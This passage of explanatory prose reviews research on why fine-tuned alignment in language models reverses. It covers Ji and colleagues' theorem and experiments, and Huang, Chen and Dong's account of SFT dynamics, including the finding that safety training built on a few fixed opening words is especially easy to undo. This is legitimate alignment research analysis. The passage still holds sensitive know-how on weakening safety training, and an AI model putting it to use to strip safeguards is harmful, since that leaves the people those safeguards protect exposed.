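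Their theorem considers a large dataset D₁, such as the pretraining text, and a smaller one D₂, such as the alignment data. Adding a little data of a third kind makes the model compress both less well, and up to a constant factor

change for D₂ ≈ (size of D₁ / size of D₂) × change for D₁

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

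The theorem assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that the model fits all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on the datasets one after another and often leave out the pretraining data during fine-tuning. The formula is therefore a possible explanation for reversal, but we can't use it to calculate how quickly a real model will lose its alignment.

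To test the general idea, Ji and colleagues saved copies of models at successive stages of SFT. They trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. The first setup gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though one difference was only 0.0002. The two setups used different text, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

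In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on fewer examples of the opposite behaviour. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Ji and colleagues see this as a rebound towards pretraining. However, their theorem seems to predict the opposite, that training on a larger alignment dataset should make the behaviour more resistant to change.

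The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with longer pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens). If long pretraining had made the models slow learners, we would expect a slower fall. But if the opposite behaviour was already common in the pretraining data, the models were partly returning to an old skill, which even a network with reduced plasticity might do quickly. The growing sensitivity to weight changes that Springer and colleagues found could also explain the TinyLlama result.

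Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without a special pull towards pretraining. In their theory, SFT has two effects on how often a model behaves as desired. One comes from the new examples, and the other pushes against the behaviour that currently dominates. In the simplest case, at a single token position, the second effect is

−(share of desired answers) × Σp² + (share of undesired answers) × Σq²

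where p and q are the token probabilities within the desired and undesired answers. Suppose that a model gives safe answers 90% of the time, always with the same first word, while its unsafe answers begin with ten different words equally often. The result is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the safe answers also had ten equally likely first words, it would be only −0.08. Safety training that relies on a few fixed opening words should therefore be especially easy to reverse.

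The theory also predicts that a model will learn a desired behaviour faster the second time, after other training has undone it. Huang and colleagues observed this in experiments on safety and on the sentiment of generated text. If the reversal had returned the model to its pretrained state, the second round should have taken as long as the first. The ten refusals that restored Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score fit this pattern, but a fair test would also train a model with no safety training on the same ten.
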